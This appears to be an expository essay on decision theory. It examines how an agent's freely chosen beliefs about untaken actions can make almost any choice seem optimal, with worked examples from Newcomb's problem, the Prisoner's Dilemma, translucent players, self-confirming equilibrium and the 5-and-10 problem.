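# Whether an agent's beliefs about what its actions would lead to can be chosen freely, and what follows for claims of optimality

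## How beliefs about untaken actions enter a choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure what they will lead to. In most versions, the agent works out how well it could expect things to go if it took each available action, then takes the action with the best prospects. This requires a belief about what each action would lead to. Since the agent will take only one of them, most of these beliefs are about actions it never takes.

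An agent that cares only about money can pick up either a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note. If it believes that each note would make it richer by its face value, it takes the ten. If it instead believes that picking up the ten would leave it with nothing, it takes the five and gets the five dollars it expected. Its belief about the ten is wrong by any ordinary standard, but nothing it sees contradicts that belief, because it never picks up the ten. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the general pattern, in which a mistaken low estimate keeps the agent away from an action and so may cut off the feedback that would correct the estimate.

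If an agent may believe anything about the actions it doesn't take, it seems that suitable beliefs could make almost any choice come out best, including the five-dollar note, and calling a choice optimal would then mean little.

### The decision rule

An action is one of the options open to the agent when it chooses. An outcome is a way things might turn out, in enough detail to cover everything the agent cares about. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome; in the examples below dollars stand in for it. Credence is degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that obeys the laws of probability. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the agent's credence that it would come about if the agent took the action:

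C(a) = Σₒ P(o if a) · U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o. The credences P(o if a) are the agent's counterfactual beliefs, and C(a) is its counterfactual expectation for the action a. Both terms apply to the action the agent ends up taking as well as the ones it rejects, since it has to compare them all before it acts. The decision rule is to choose the a that maximises C(a).

A good deal hangs on the small word "if". An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why. A student reasons that she will either pass her exam or not. If she will pass, studying is wasted effort, and if she will not pass, studying is again wasted effort, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* puts numbers on a case like hers. The student values passing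 without any fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. She is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she does not. So

C(study) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1

C(don't study) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

and she studies. Had she put her chance of passing without study at anything above 30%, the second figure would have overtaken the first and she would have gone out instead. Her belief about the option she rejects does as much to fix her choice as her belief about the option she takes.

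After the exam, she can check only one of the two figures against experience. Because she studied, her result is evidence about the 90%, but a single result is weak evidence, and she would learn more from the average over many exams. The result gives her no direct evidence about the 20%, the figure for not studying. She may have other evidence for it, such as her own earlier exams or her friends' results, but then she has to judge whether that evidence applies to this exam, for which she did study.

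An agent's beliefs are correct about the chosen action when that action yields what the agent expected. The agent that took the five-dollar note meets this standard because it expected five dollars and got them. It would also have met the standard with any other expectation for the ten that still ranked the five higher.

### Three ways of filling in the expectation

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write expected utility in the same general form and treat the main schools of decision theory as rival interpretations of the "if". They draw on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which shows that any agent whose preferences and beliefs under various suppositions satisfy certain axioms will want to maximise expected utility, relative to some set of constraints on what it believes would follow from its actions. The theorem does not specify which constraints. Joyce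 writes that decision theories should be seen as "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reads "if" as "given the information that". The agent supposes it has learned that it takes a, and works out what else it would then expect:

C(a) = E(U | A=a) = Σₒ P(o | A=a) · U(o), where P(o | A=a) = P(o and A=a) / P(A=a)

This is the conditional expectation of utility. The ratio is undefined for an action to which the agent gives probability zero. One attraction of EDT is that it uses only the agent's credences and utilities, and not the notion of a cause, which many philosophers have found obscure.

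Critics of EDT reply that learning that something happened differs from supposing that it had happened. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with Germany's attempt to build nuclear weapons in the Second World War. If we learned that the attempt succeeded in 1944, we would infer that something, perhaps sabotage, prevented Hitler from using the weapons, since we know he didn't use them. But if the attempt had succeeded, he probably would have used them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with banknotes. If we learn that a sensible person picked up a one-dollar note rather than a hundred-dollar note, we can infer that she probably had a good reason. Perhaps a stranger nearby was buying one-dollar notes for a thousand dollars. But if she had taken the one instead of the hundred, with everything else unchanged, she would have been poorer.

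Causal decision theory (CDT) uses supposition of the second kind. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published its best-known form in 1978, building on a proposal that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter six years earlier. They replace conditional probabilities with credences in counterfactual conditionals:

C(a) = Σₒ P(a □→ o) · U(o)

Here "a □→ o" means "if the agent were to do a, o would happen". The agent holds fixed whatever its action cannot influence, such as the past, and lets the rest vary with the action. Philosophers disagree about what makes such conditionals true.

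The formula assumes that there is always a fact about which outcome an action would lead to. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows how this causes trouble, using a bet that costs 100 dollars and pays 1 dollar if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land. Then "you would lose 99 dollars" and "you would lose 100 dollars" are both false, and a well-informed agent gives each of them credence zero. The formula's sum is therefore zero, which makes a terrible bet look no worse than declining it. Later versions of CDT fix this problem. David Lewis had the agent average over hypotheses about how the things it cares about, or their chances, depend on its actions. Joyce had the agent shift its credence in each possible world to nearby worlds in which it performs the action. When outcomes are determinate, and given some further assumptions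 that Gallow spells out, these versions all assign the same values as Gibbard and Harper's.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, begins from the thought that a decision is the output of a procedure, and that other parts of the world may contain a copy or a good model of that procedure. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. When an agent imagines its own procedure giving a different output, it should on this view imagine the copies and the competent predictions of that procedure changing as well:

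C(a) = E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

In this formula P stands for the agent's credences, x for what it has observed, and G for a graph of what depends on what. FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the decision procedure on those inputs. The "do" operator, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT's version in the same notation is C(a) = E(U | do(A=a)), where the variable A is the physical act and the graph contains only causal links. FDT's graph must also contain mathematical links, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no one yet has a method for working these out from observation. They also accept that an agent using FDT has to reason about impossibilities, because a fixed procedure cannot give a different output on the same input.

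These differences do not matter for most everyday choices. The three expectations are equal whenever the action causes everything that correlates with it. An agent with ordinary beliefs about banknotes, and no prior certainty about what it will do, takes the ten under all three theories.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which the theories lead to different choices, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box contains 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box contains either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if and only if she forecast that the agent would take that box alone. Her forecasts of such choices are right 99% of the time. Nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes contain. The agent knows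 all of this.

Under EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its conditional expectation is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars. Taking both is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so its conditional expectation is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars. Under CDT, the agent has some credence p that the opaque box is full, and p is the same for both actions because the action has no influence on the contents. The expected value of taking both is therefore exactly 1,000 dollars higher for every value of p. Under FDT, the forecast varies with the output of the agent's procedure because the predictor has modelled that procedure, and the figures are the same as for EDT.

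| Theory | C(opaque box only), dollars | C(both boxes), dollars | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 990,000 | 11,000 | take one box |
| CDT | 1,000,000 × p | 1,000,000 × p + 1,000 | take both |
| FDT | 990,000 | 11,000 | take one box |

EDT and FDT reach these figures by different reasoning, as a second standard case, the smoking lesion problem, shows. Here smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of its carriers a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under EDT the agent refrains, by the same arithmetic that favoured one box, since smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Under both CDT and FDT it smokes, in FDT's case because the lesion does not model anyone's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares think the case is badly confused and would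 like philosophers to drop it, because nobody would smoke in a population of agents that follow EDT, and the correlation that leads them to refrain would not exist.

Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem takes only the opaque box and finds the million. A causal decision theorist will say that the agent would have had $1,001,000 if it had taken both boxes. A functional decision theorist will say that if the agent's decision procedure had chosen both boxes, the opaque box would very probably have been empty. Both accept that the agent received a million dollars, so seeing what was in the box does not settle their disagreement about what taking both would have led to.

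The winnings of earlier players do not settle the question either. Both sides agree that most people who took one box left rich. Defenders of taking both reply that those who left with 1,000 dollars had faced an empty box and never had a chance at the million. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* compares this to a choice between two buttons, labelled "dark" and "blonde". Pressing the button that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets a million, but it does not follow that dark-haired people should have pressed it. Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that Newcomb's problem is fair, because the predictor responds only to what agents will choose, and anyone who predictably takes one box can expect the million.

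### Rational choice and admissible belief

Disputes of this kind easily confuse whether an agent chose rationally given its beliefs with whether it was entitled to those beliefs, that is, whether they were admissible. The agent that takes five dollars because it expects nothing from the ten chose rationally given its beliefs, since 5 is more than 0. Anyone who wants to criticise it has to argue that its beliefs were inadmissible.

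Yudkowsky and Soares isolate the first question by stipulating that every agent they examine has an accurate model of the problem it faces. They note that if an agent modeled a chess game as checkers, its performance would reveal little about its skill at making decisions. This is a reasonable way to compare decision rules, but it presupposes an answer to the second question. For CDT and FDT, the model includes the graph G, which includes claims about what would follow from actions the agent never takes.

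The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between two standards for judging an act. Conditional rationality is judged given the agent's circumstances, without counting earlier mistakes that led to the act, while nonconditional rationality also depends on those mistakes. If beliefs count among the circumstances, taking the five-dollar note is conditionally rational, but whether it is nonconditionally rational depends on how the agent came to expect nothing from taking the ten.

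An admissible belief need not be true. Suppose rescuers can block one of two mine shafts against a flood but do not know which shaft the trapped miners are in. Given all the facts, they should block the shaft with the miners in it, but given what they know, they should arguably block neither. They could reasonably give the two shafts even odds, although the miners are all in one of them. Someone could remove the rescuers' uncertainty by going to look. Someone can also check afterwards that the ten-dollar note is genuine, but concluding from this what the agent would have received by picking it up takes a further assumption. In Newcomb's problem, the schools disagree about the corresponding assumption, so even when everyone can look inside the opaque box, they give different answers about what the other choice would have yielded.

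## Beliefs that make a chosen action come out best

One false belief was enough to make the agent with the two banknotes take the five. Similarly, for almost any action in almost any problem, someone who knows the action's reward can write down beliefs that lead the agent to take that action, get the reward it expected, and never see evidence against them.

### The construction and its limit

Suppose an agent must choose one of two or more actions. Let u(a) be the payoff that action a would truly yield, and let m be the lowest payoff that the agent can believe any action to have. The limit m reflects what the agent knows about the problem in general. Someone who picks up banknotes may be sure, for example, that no note will leave her poorer than she was. Now pick any target action t with u(t) > m, and give the agent these counterfactual expectations:

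C(t) = u(t)

C(b) = m for every other action b

Since u(t) > m, C(t) is higher than C(b) for every other b, so an agent that maximises C takes t. It receives u(t), as it expected, so its beliefs about t are correct. Any false beliefs it has are about actions it doesn't take, and the payoff from t is no evidence against them. If the agent faces the same choice again, it takes t again. Where chance affects the payoffs, u(t) is an average, and the agent also needs the right probabilities for the outcomes of t, so that the frequencies it sees over many rounds match its beliefs.

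The condition u(t) > m is necessary. If u(t) = m, an agent that is correct about t has C(t) = m and cannot expect less than m from any other action. So t can at best tie with the others, and whether the agent takes it depends on how it breaks ties. If u(t) < m, the agent cannot hold a correct expectation for t.

Take three actions that pay 2, 5 and 10, with m = 0:

| | First action | Second action | Third action |
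|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Expectations that support the best action | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Expectations that support the worst action | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With the expectations in the bottom row, the agent takes the worst action and gets the 2 it expected, which is 8 less than it could have had. If the agent learns that every action pays at least 2, then m rises to 2, and the worst action can at best tie with the other two at 2. The middle action can still come out best, with expectations of 2, 5 and 2.

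The construction uses more false beliefs than it needs. The agent has to underestimate only the action that pays 10 in order to take the one that pays 5, and it can be right about the one that pays 2. It can take the action that pays 10 without any false beliefs. The agent in the middle row of the table is wrong about two of the three actions, but an observer who saw only its choices and payoffs could not tell it from an agent with true beliefs.

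The limit may also differ between actions. Let m(b) be the lowest payoff that the agent can believe action b has. By the same argument, the agent can hold beliefs that are correct about t and make t strictly best exactly when u(t) > m(b) for every other action b. So if the agent knows that even one alternative has a payoff at least as high as t's, it cannot strictly prefer t while being correct about it, however little it knows about the other actions.

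The argument also applies to policies, which assign an action to each possible history of observations. Suppose the agent sees one of two signals and then chooses among the three actions above, which gives nine possible policies. For any one of them, we apply the construction once for each signal, with the action that the policy prescribes as the target. Because every payoff is above 0, each of the nine policies is optimal under some beliefs, including the policy of taking the worst action whatever the signal. When the agent acts many times, an action's payoff has to include everything the agent would get later by following the policy. Applying the construction at every history then makes the agent follow the policy throughout. This fixes the agent's beliefs one history at a time, and deriving them all from a single prior over whole environments is a separate task.

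An agent can come to hold such beliefs without anyone planting them. An unlucky first experience with an action can produce them, and an agent that chooses by proving things about itself can arrive at them through a proof that makes its own conclusion true.

### Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor

To set up the beliefs, one needs to know only the target action's true payoff, so the construction also works in problems where people disagree about what the other actions would have yielded.

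Newcomb's problem is one of these. Suppose that the predictor is always right. An agent that takes only the opaque box then receives 1,000,000 dollars, and an agent that takes both boxes receives 1,000, because the predictor has left the opaque box empty. All sides accept this much. Consider two agents with different beliefs:

| What the agent believes | C(opaque box only), dollars | C(both boxes), dollars | Choice | Dollars received |
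|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contents would match whichever choice it made | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | opaque box only | 1,000,000 |
| The opaque box is empty whatever it does | 0 | 1,000 | both boxes | 1,000 |

Each agent is correct about the action it chooses. The agent that takes one box expects a million and gets it. The agent that takes both expects the opaque box to be empty, and it is. Each could play a thousand rounds without being surprised. Watching each other play need not surprise them either, since the agent that takes both boxes can say, as defenders of that choice do, that the other was lucky to face a full box.

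Requiring an agent to be correct about its chosen action does rule out some beliefs here. An agent that is sure the opaque box is full whatever it does expects 1,001,000 dollars from taking both boxes, takes both, and gets 1,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes whatever she believes about the contents, so she is correct only if she is sure that the opaque box is empty. If she knows that the predictor is perfect and that she will take both boxes, she will be sure of this even without the requirement. The requirement therefore rules out a mistake that a causal decision theorist might make, but both she and someone who takes one box can meet it.

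### One set of beliefs per problem, or one rule for all of them

A claim that an agent is optimal across a class of problems can mean two things, which differ in the order of "every" and "some":

- For every problem in the class, there are some beliefs under which the agent does best.
- There is some rule for forming beliefs under which the agent does best in every problem in the class.

The problem-by-problem claim is trivial. For any given problem, one can find the best action and make it the target of the construction, or give the agent true beliefs. Whoever chooses the beliefs must already know the answer and supplies it to the agent through them. By the same reasoning, for every problem whose worst action yields more than m, there are beliefs under which the agent does as badly as possible. If the problem-by-problem claim were a reason to praise the agent's way of deciding, this result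 would be an equally good reason to condemn it.

The claim that a single rule for forming beliefs is optimal across a class of problems can be false. Such a rule has to produce beliefs from what the agent can observe before it acts. Consider two problems in which an agent chooses between two closed doors that look alike. In one, the left door has a reward of 10 and the right door a reward of 5, and in the other the rewards are swapped. In each problem, some beliefs lead the agent to the 10. But the agent observes the same thing in both, so any rule gives it the same beliefs in both. If it always picks the same door on those beliefs, it gets only 5 in one of the problems, and if it tosses a coin, it averages 7.5 in each. So no rule is optimal for this class. If someone truthfully labels the doors with their rewards, the rule "believe the label" is optimal.

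A rule that is optimal for one class may fail outside it. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, describes Bob, a traveller in Italy who wants a hot shower. The right-hand tap is marked "c". Bob takes this to mean "cold" and turns on the other tap, but "c" stands for "caldo", meaning hot, and he gets cold water. His rule for reading taps works in every bathroom with English labels. Bob is still rational by Bonanno's definition, because he takes the action that his beliefs favour. He discovers his mistake because it was partly about the tap he turned on.

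Whether a rule for forming beliefs is optimal depends on the class of problems, as Newcomb's problem shows. Suppose the class contains only Newcomb problems with a perfect predictor. A rule is then optimal if it makes the agent believe that the opaque box would hold a million dollars if it took only that box and would be empty if it took both, because the agent gets the million every time. Now add a problem that looks the same to the agent, but in which a coin toss decided whether the opaque box was filled. An agent with that rule takes one box and averages 500,000 dollars, while an agent that takes both averages 501,000. A theorem that an agent is optimal therefore has to specify which problems it covers and what the agent can observe in them, and the rule has to be fixed before anyone picks the problem.

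### Free beliefs about other players

In a game, a player's payoff depends on the other players' actions as well as her own. She may know the payoff from every combination of moves and still be free to believe anything about how the others would act if she acted differently. But she cannot expect an action to bring her less than the lowest payoff listed for it in the payoff table.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard example. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, at the same time. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, uses these payoffs, with Player 1's first:

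| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The usual argument for defecting is that Player 1 gets more by defecting whatever Player 2 does, 3 rather than 2 if Player 2 cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if Player 2 defects. This argument holds Player 2's move fixed while Player 1 compares her options. Bonanno considers a Player 1 who instead believes that Player 2 will make the same move she does. Her counterfactual expectations are C(cooperate) = 2 and C(defect) = 1, so she cooperates.

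If both players think this way, both expect 2 and both get 2. Neither defects, so neither sees how the other would have acted alongside a defection. But if Player 2 simply defects, Player 1 gets 0 instead of the 2 she expected, so her beliefs about the chosen action are wrong.

An agent's beliefs about the actions she doesn't take can be wrong without any sign of it, and the error can support either cooperating or defecting. Bonanno gives a formal model in which both players cooperate, and Player 2 would have cooperated even if Player 1 had defected. Player 1 would have got 3 by defecting, but she believes she would have got 1. He also describes a Player 1 who doesn't know that her opponent is a computer programmed to copy her choice. She expects her opponent to defect whatever she does, so she defects and gets the 1 she expected. Cooperating would have given her 2. Her situation resembles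 that of an agent that takes both boxes from a perfect predictor, except that her choice causes the computer's, so a causal decision theorist would also say that she is wrong about the alternative.

### Where known payoffs stop the construction

Freely chosen beliefs can support either move with Bonanno's payoffs, but not with all others. A general test shows which actions such beliefs can support. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) drop the assumption that when one player changes moves, the other players' moves stay the same. They call players translucent if each may believe that others would notice a switch and respond.

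Their opening example has two large firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain r, and being sued costs a large amount p. Each firm discusses the decision with its board, so its plan may leak. Suppose a firm expects the other to sue only if it hears of a plan to sue it. If the chance of a leak is ε, the expected payoff is r − εp for suing and 0 for not suing. With r = 1 and p = 20, a firm holds back once it puts the chance of a leak above 5%. With Bonanno's payoffs, the same reasoning gives 3 − 2ε for defecting and 2 for cooperating, so a player would have to think a leak more likely than not before cooperating. The chance of a leak needed to deter a player depends on how much the other's response would hurt her.

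Halpern and Pass then let players hold any beliefs about each other's responses. The actions that no such beliefs can justify are exactly the minimax dominated ones, meaning those whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other action.

To prove one direction, suppose that some action b minimax dominates t, so the best payoff from t is lower than the worst payoff from b. Whatever the player believes about the others, C(t) is at most the best payoff from t and C(b) is at least the worst payoff from b. So C(t) < C(b), and she does not take t. For the other direction, suppose that no action minimax dominates t. Let the player believe that the others are making whichever moves are best for her when she takes t, and that if she switched to any other action b, they would make whichever moves are worst for her when she takes b. Then C(t) is the best payoff from t,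 C(b) is the worst payoff from b, and C(t) is at least as high as C(b). This is the basic construction again, except that each action's expected payoff must lie within the range given for it in the payoff table. A tie is enough to support t, because Halpern and Pass call an action rational if no other has a higher expectation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperation passes the test because the best it can bring is 2 and the worst that defection can bring is 1. If the payoff for mutual defection rises from 1 to 2.5, cooperation fails. Even a player who is certain that the other would reward her cooperation and punish her defection then expects 2 from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting, so she defects. But the altered game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, which by definition gives both players more if both cooperate than if both defect. Freely chosen beliefs can therefore support cooperation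 in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

An action has to be very bad to fail this test. As *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) points out, any action that fails it also fails the classical test of rationalizability. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the moves of other players who reason in the same way, and the player holds that belief fixed while she compares her options. Halpern and Pass prove that if one player's switch to another action cannot change the others' moves or beliefs, only the rationalizable actions survive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such action is defection. Cooperation can survive only if one player's move is supposed to be linked to the other's.

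So far the player may be wrong about the action she takes, expecting the best case and not getting it. Halpern and Pass give a game in which one player can have 100 for certain, or can take a risky action that yields 150 or 50 depending on the other player's move. If she can choose her beliefs freely, she can justify the risky action by expecting 150. But if she knows the other player is making the move that leads to 50, no belief about what would happen if she switched can justify it, since the safe action yields 100 in any case. Halpern and Pass show that when players know each other's actual moves, each must be getting at least her maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee herself. This is the earlier condition on u(t) and m(b), with ties allowed.

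Halpern and Pass's main theorem also requires that the other players' imagined responses make sense for those players. Every player is rational, believes that the others would still be rational even if she switched actions, believes that they believe the same of the rest, and so on. They call this common counterfactual belief of rationality. The actions compatible with it are those that remain after one deletes every minimax-dominated action, then every action that is minimax dominated among those left, and so on until there are none to delete.

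They describe a number game that shows that the repetition matters. Two players each announce a whole number from 1 to 3. Both receive the lower of the two numbers, and if the numbers differ, the player who announced the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 brings at most 1, while announcing 2 or 3 brings at least 1.5, so no rational player announces 1. A player could still try to justify announcing 2, which brings at most 2, by believing that if she announced 3 the other would announce 1 and leave her with 1.5. But once 1 is ruled out, announcing 3 brings at least 2.5, so 2 is ruled out as well and both players announce 3.

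The theorem compares each action only with other definite actions, not with random mixtures of them. Suppose a safe action yields 1, and two risky actions each yield 4 or 0 depending on the other player's move, where any move that yields 4 for one risky action yields 0 for the other. The player can justify the safe action by believing that, whichever risky action she took, the other player would make the move that leaves her with 0. But choosing between the risky actions by a fair coin toss would yield 2 on average against any fixed move. If she had a coin, she could justify the safe action only by believing that the other player's move would depend on how it landed.

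Some people may hold beliefs of this kind. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses translucency to explain why people in experiments often cooperate when defecting would earn them more money.

### Beliefs that repeated play never contradicts

Economists had already studied beliefs that are right about what happens and possibly wrong about everything else. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs need to be correct only at the points that play reaches. However often the players repeat the equilibrium, none of them sees anything that contradicts her beliefs. The basic construction describes the same condition for a single agent.

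With several players, such beliefs can be wrong in ways that a single agent's cannot. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses a game in which Players 1 and 2 can each carry on as normal or hand the next move to Player 3, who goes left or right. Player 1 would hand over the move if he expected left, and Player 2 would if she expected right. Player 1 expects right and Player 2 expects left, so both carry on. At least one of them is wrong, but neither finds out because Player 3 never moves.

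Dekel and colleagues object that beliefs of this kind may ignore what players know about each other's interests. In a simpler game, Player 1 can end the game at once or let Player 2 choose between two moves, one of which would hurt Player 1. If he expects the harmful move, he ends the game and never learns whether he was right. But if he knows that the harmful move would also hurt Player 2, he should expect her not to make it, and he should let her choose. Their refined equilibrium requires players to reason this way only about opponents who have so far behaved as expected, because an opponent who has done something surprising may have different interests from the ones everyone assumed.

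This restriction works much like deleting dominated actions in the number game. In both cases, a player who knows what the others want is less free to believe that they will respond in convenient ways. But the two cases differ in which beliefs were free to begin with, and this matters for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a self-confirming equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) explain, the players see how each round of the game ended, and their beliefs have to fit what they have seen. A round of the Prisoner's Dilemma ends with both moves visible, so a player who has always seen her opponent cooperate must believe that the opponent cooperates. Her best response is to defect and collect 3.

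Bonanno's cooperator avoids this because she believes that her opponent would have moved differently if she had. The standard definition of a strategy rules out this belief. When players move at the same time, a strategy is just a move, so the opponent's strategy cannot depend on a move he hasn't seen. Self-confirming equilibrium allows players to be wrong about how others would reply to moves that those others would observe. Translucency extends this freedom to simultaneous moves.

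Such errors can do great harm in practice. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs about untried play "superstitions" and find them in economic policy too. The Lucas critique is the warning that a pattern in past data may break down once a government acts on it, because people will respond to the new policy. A policymaker who trusts the pattern has a false belief about a policy that nobody has tried. Adopting the policy reveals the mistake, whereas in a self-confirming equilibrium nobody takes the action that would reveal it.

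### The case for ruling out the cooperator's beliefs

Many game theorists and philosophers would say that Bonanno's cooperator is not justified in her beliefs, because she seems to believe that switching to defection would cause Player 2 to switch as well. As Bonanno sets out their argument, the players choose at the same time, each without knowing the other's choice, so nothing Player 1 does can change what Player 2 does. William Harper holds that causal independence is built into this way of representing a game, and Robert Stalnaker holds that strategies chosen independently cannot influence each other.

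Bonanno turns the objection into a condition on beliefs. When a player supposes that she makes a different move, this must not change which moves she thinks her opponent might make. A player who expects cooperation then compares 2 with 3, and one who expects defection compares 0 with 1, so she defects either way. Game theorists often assume the condition without stating it. In Robert Aumann's 1987 definition of rationality, a player assesses all her options against one unchanging belief about the other players. Hyun Song Shin made the condition an explicit axiom and got the same verdicts as Aumann. Oliver Board started from counterfactuals, without that axiom, and proved that his verdicts match Aumann's if and only if the condition holds.

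This argument depends on the player believing that the moves are independent. The firms that worry about leaks do not believe this, and their worry is not absurd. It would not be absurd, either, for a player to believe that her opponent is a computer that copies her. A critic can say that such players have misdescribed the game or lack evidence for a leak, but not that they are confused about causes. Bonanno makes the related point that whether a choice is rational depends on whether the player believes the moves are independent, not on whether they are.

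A player who accepts that her move has no influence on the other player's, but still believes that the two would match, is harder to defend. Bonanno collects several attempts. Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green compare the players to a pair of particles in quantum mechanics whose measured properties agree although neither acts on the other. Wolfgang Spohn suggests that the players may see their decisions as having a common cause. Aumann himself allows beliefs like this about other people. In one of his examples, a third player knows that the other two went to the same business school but not what it teaches, so she thinks they will probably act alike but can't say how. If she may believe that about them, it is not obvious why either of them may not believe it too. Bonanno concludes that the cooperator's beliefs may be far-fetched but are "not necessarily irrational".

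The business school example supports cooperating less than it seems to. The third player would learn what one graduate did and use it to predict the other's move, whereas the cooperator has to imagine acting differently herself. Suppose the school taught both graduates to cooperate. If she were to defect anyway, the other graduate would still have had the same lessons and would presumably still cooperate. So a causal decision theorist can accept that their moves are correlated and still defect. For an evidential decision theorist, a strong enough correlation is a reason to cooperate. If she has credence q that the two moves will match, whichever she makes, her conditional expectation is 2q for cooperating and 3 − 2q for defecting, so she cooperates when q is above three quarters.

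The case for excluding the cooperator's beliefs therefore relies on a causal reading of "if", at least against a player who grants that the moves are independent. Her experience gives her no reason to adopt that reading, because two players who cooperate in every round, each convinced that if she had defected the other would have too, see exactly what they expected.

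## Actions the agent can rule out: undefined conditionals and self-fulfilling proofs

Experience does not correct the beliefs in these examples. An agent's credences must obey the laws of probability and its inferences must obey logic, but these requirements barely constrain what it expects from an action once it is certain that it will not take that action.

### Dividing by zero

Suppose an agent that follows EDT is certain it will take the five-dollar note. To evaluate the ten, it needs conditional credences, and the ratio formula gives

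P(gets 10 | A=10) = P(gets 10 and A=10) / P(A=10) = 0/0

The numerator is zero because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts. The result is 0/0, which is undefined, not zero. Multiplying out the formula gives P(gets 10 and A=10) = P(gets 10 | A=10) × P(A=10). Here that becomes 0 = r × 0, which is true for every number r, so the formula does not constrain the conditional probability.

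An idealised agent can easily reach this kind of certainty. The laws of probability require credence 1 in every logical truth, so, as Demski and Garrabrant note, a perfectly coherent agent that knows its own program should know what it will do. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic agent in a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action except one. CDT avoids dividing by zero by using credences in counterfactual conditionals, but the agent still needs a source for those credences.

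If the agent gives an action a small positive credence, the ratio is defined but can still be unreasonable. An agent that gives a one-in-a-million chance to taking the ten can assign all of that probability to cases where the note is worthless. Its credences are coherent, but its conditional expectation for the ten is zero, so it takes the five. It might reason, for instance, that it would take the ten only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits. This worry leads some theorists to have agents explore.

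### Primitive conditional probabilities

Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi each proposed axioms on which conditional probability comes first and does not depend on a ratio. A Popper function assigns a number P(X | Y) directly to pairs of propositions, and the ordinary probability of X is its probability given a tautology. Leaving aside impossible conditions, there are two main requirements. For each Y, the numbers P(X | Y) obey the usual laws of probability, with P(Y | Y) = 1. And for all X, Y and Z,

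P(X and Y | Z) = P(X | Y and Z) × P(Y | Z)

When P(Y | Z) is positive, this equation gives the ratio formula. When P(Y | Z) is zero, P(X | Y and Z) still has a value, but the equation does not determine it.

There are good reasons to want conditional probabilities given events of probability zero. If someone picks a point at random on the surface of a sphere, the chance that it lies exactly on the equator is zero. Yet given that it does, the chance that it lies on the western half of the equator seems to be one half. The symmetry of the sphere suggests this answer, but the probability axioms also allow others.

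In the banknote example, suppose the agent considers three possible worlds. In w₁ it takes the five and gets 5, in w₂ it takes the ten and gets 10, and in w₃ it takes the ten and gets nothing. One way to build a Popper function is to rank the worlds and, given any information, put all credence in the highest-ranked world that fits it.

| Ranking, highest first | P(A=5) | E(U given A=5) | E(U given A=10) |
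|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂, w₃ | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| w₁, w₃, w₂ | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Both rankings satisfy the axioms and agree on every unconditional credence, but they lead to different choices. With the upper ranking, the agent would take the ten despite being certain that it would take the five. If an agent maximises conditional expectation and is rightly certain that it will take the five, it must expect 5 or less from the ten. Requiring its beliefs to fit its own choice therefore permits the false belief about the ten while excluding the true one.

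One can also read such a ranking as the order in which the agent would give up its beliefs if it learned that it had done something unexpected. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes an agent that gives up the wrong belief. It knows that it always picks the larger sum. When it supposes that it picks five dollars over ten, it keeps this belief about itself and concludes that five dollars must be more than ten. It therefore picks the five.

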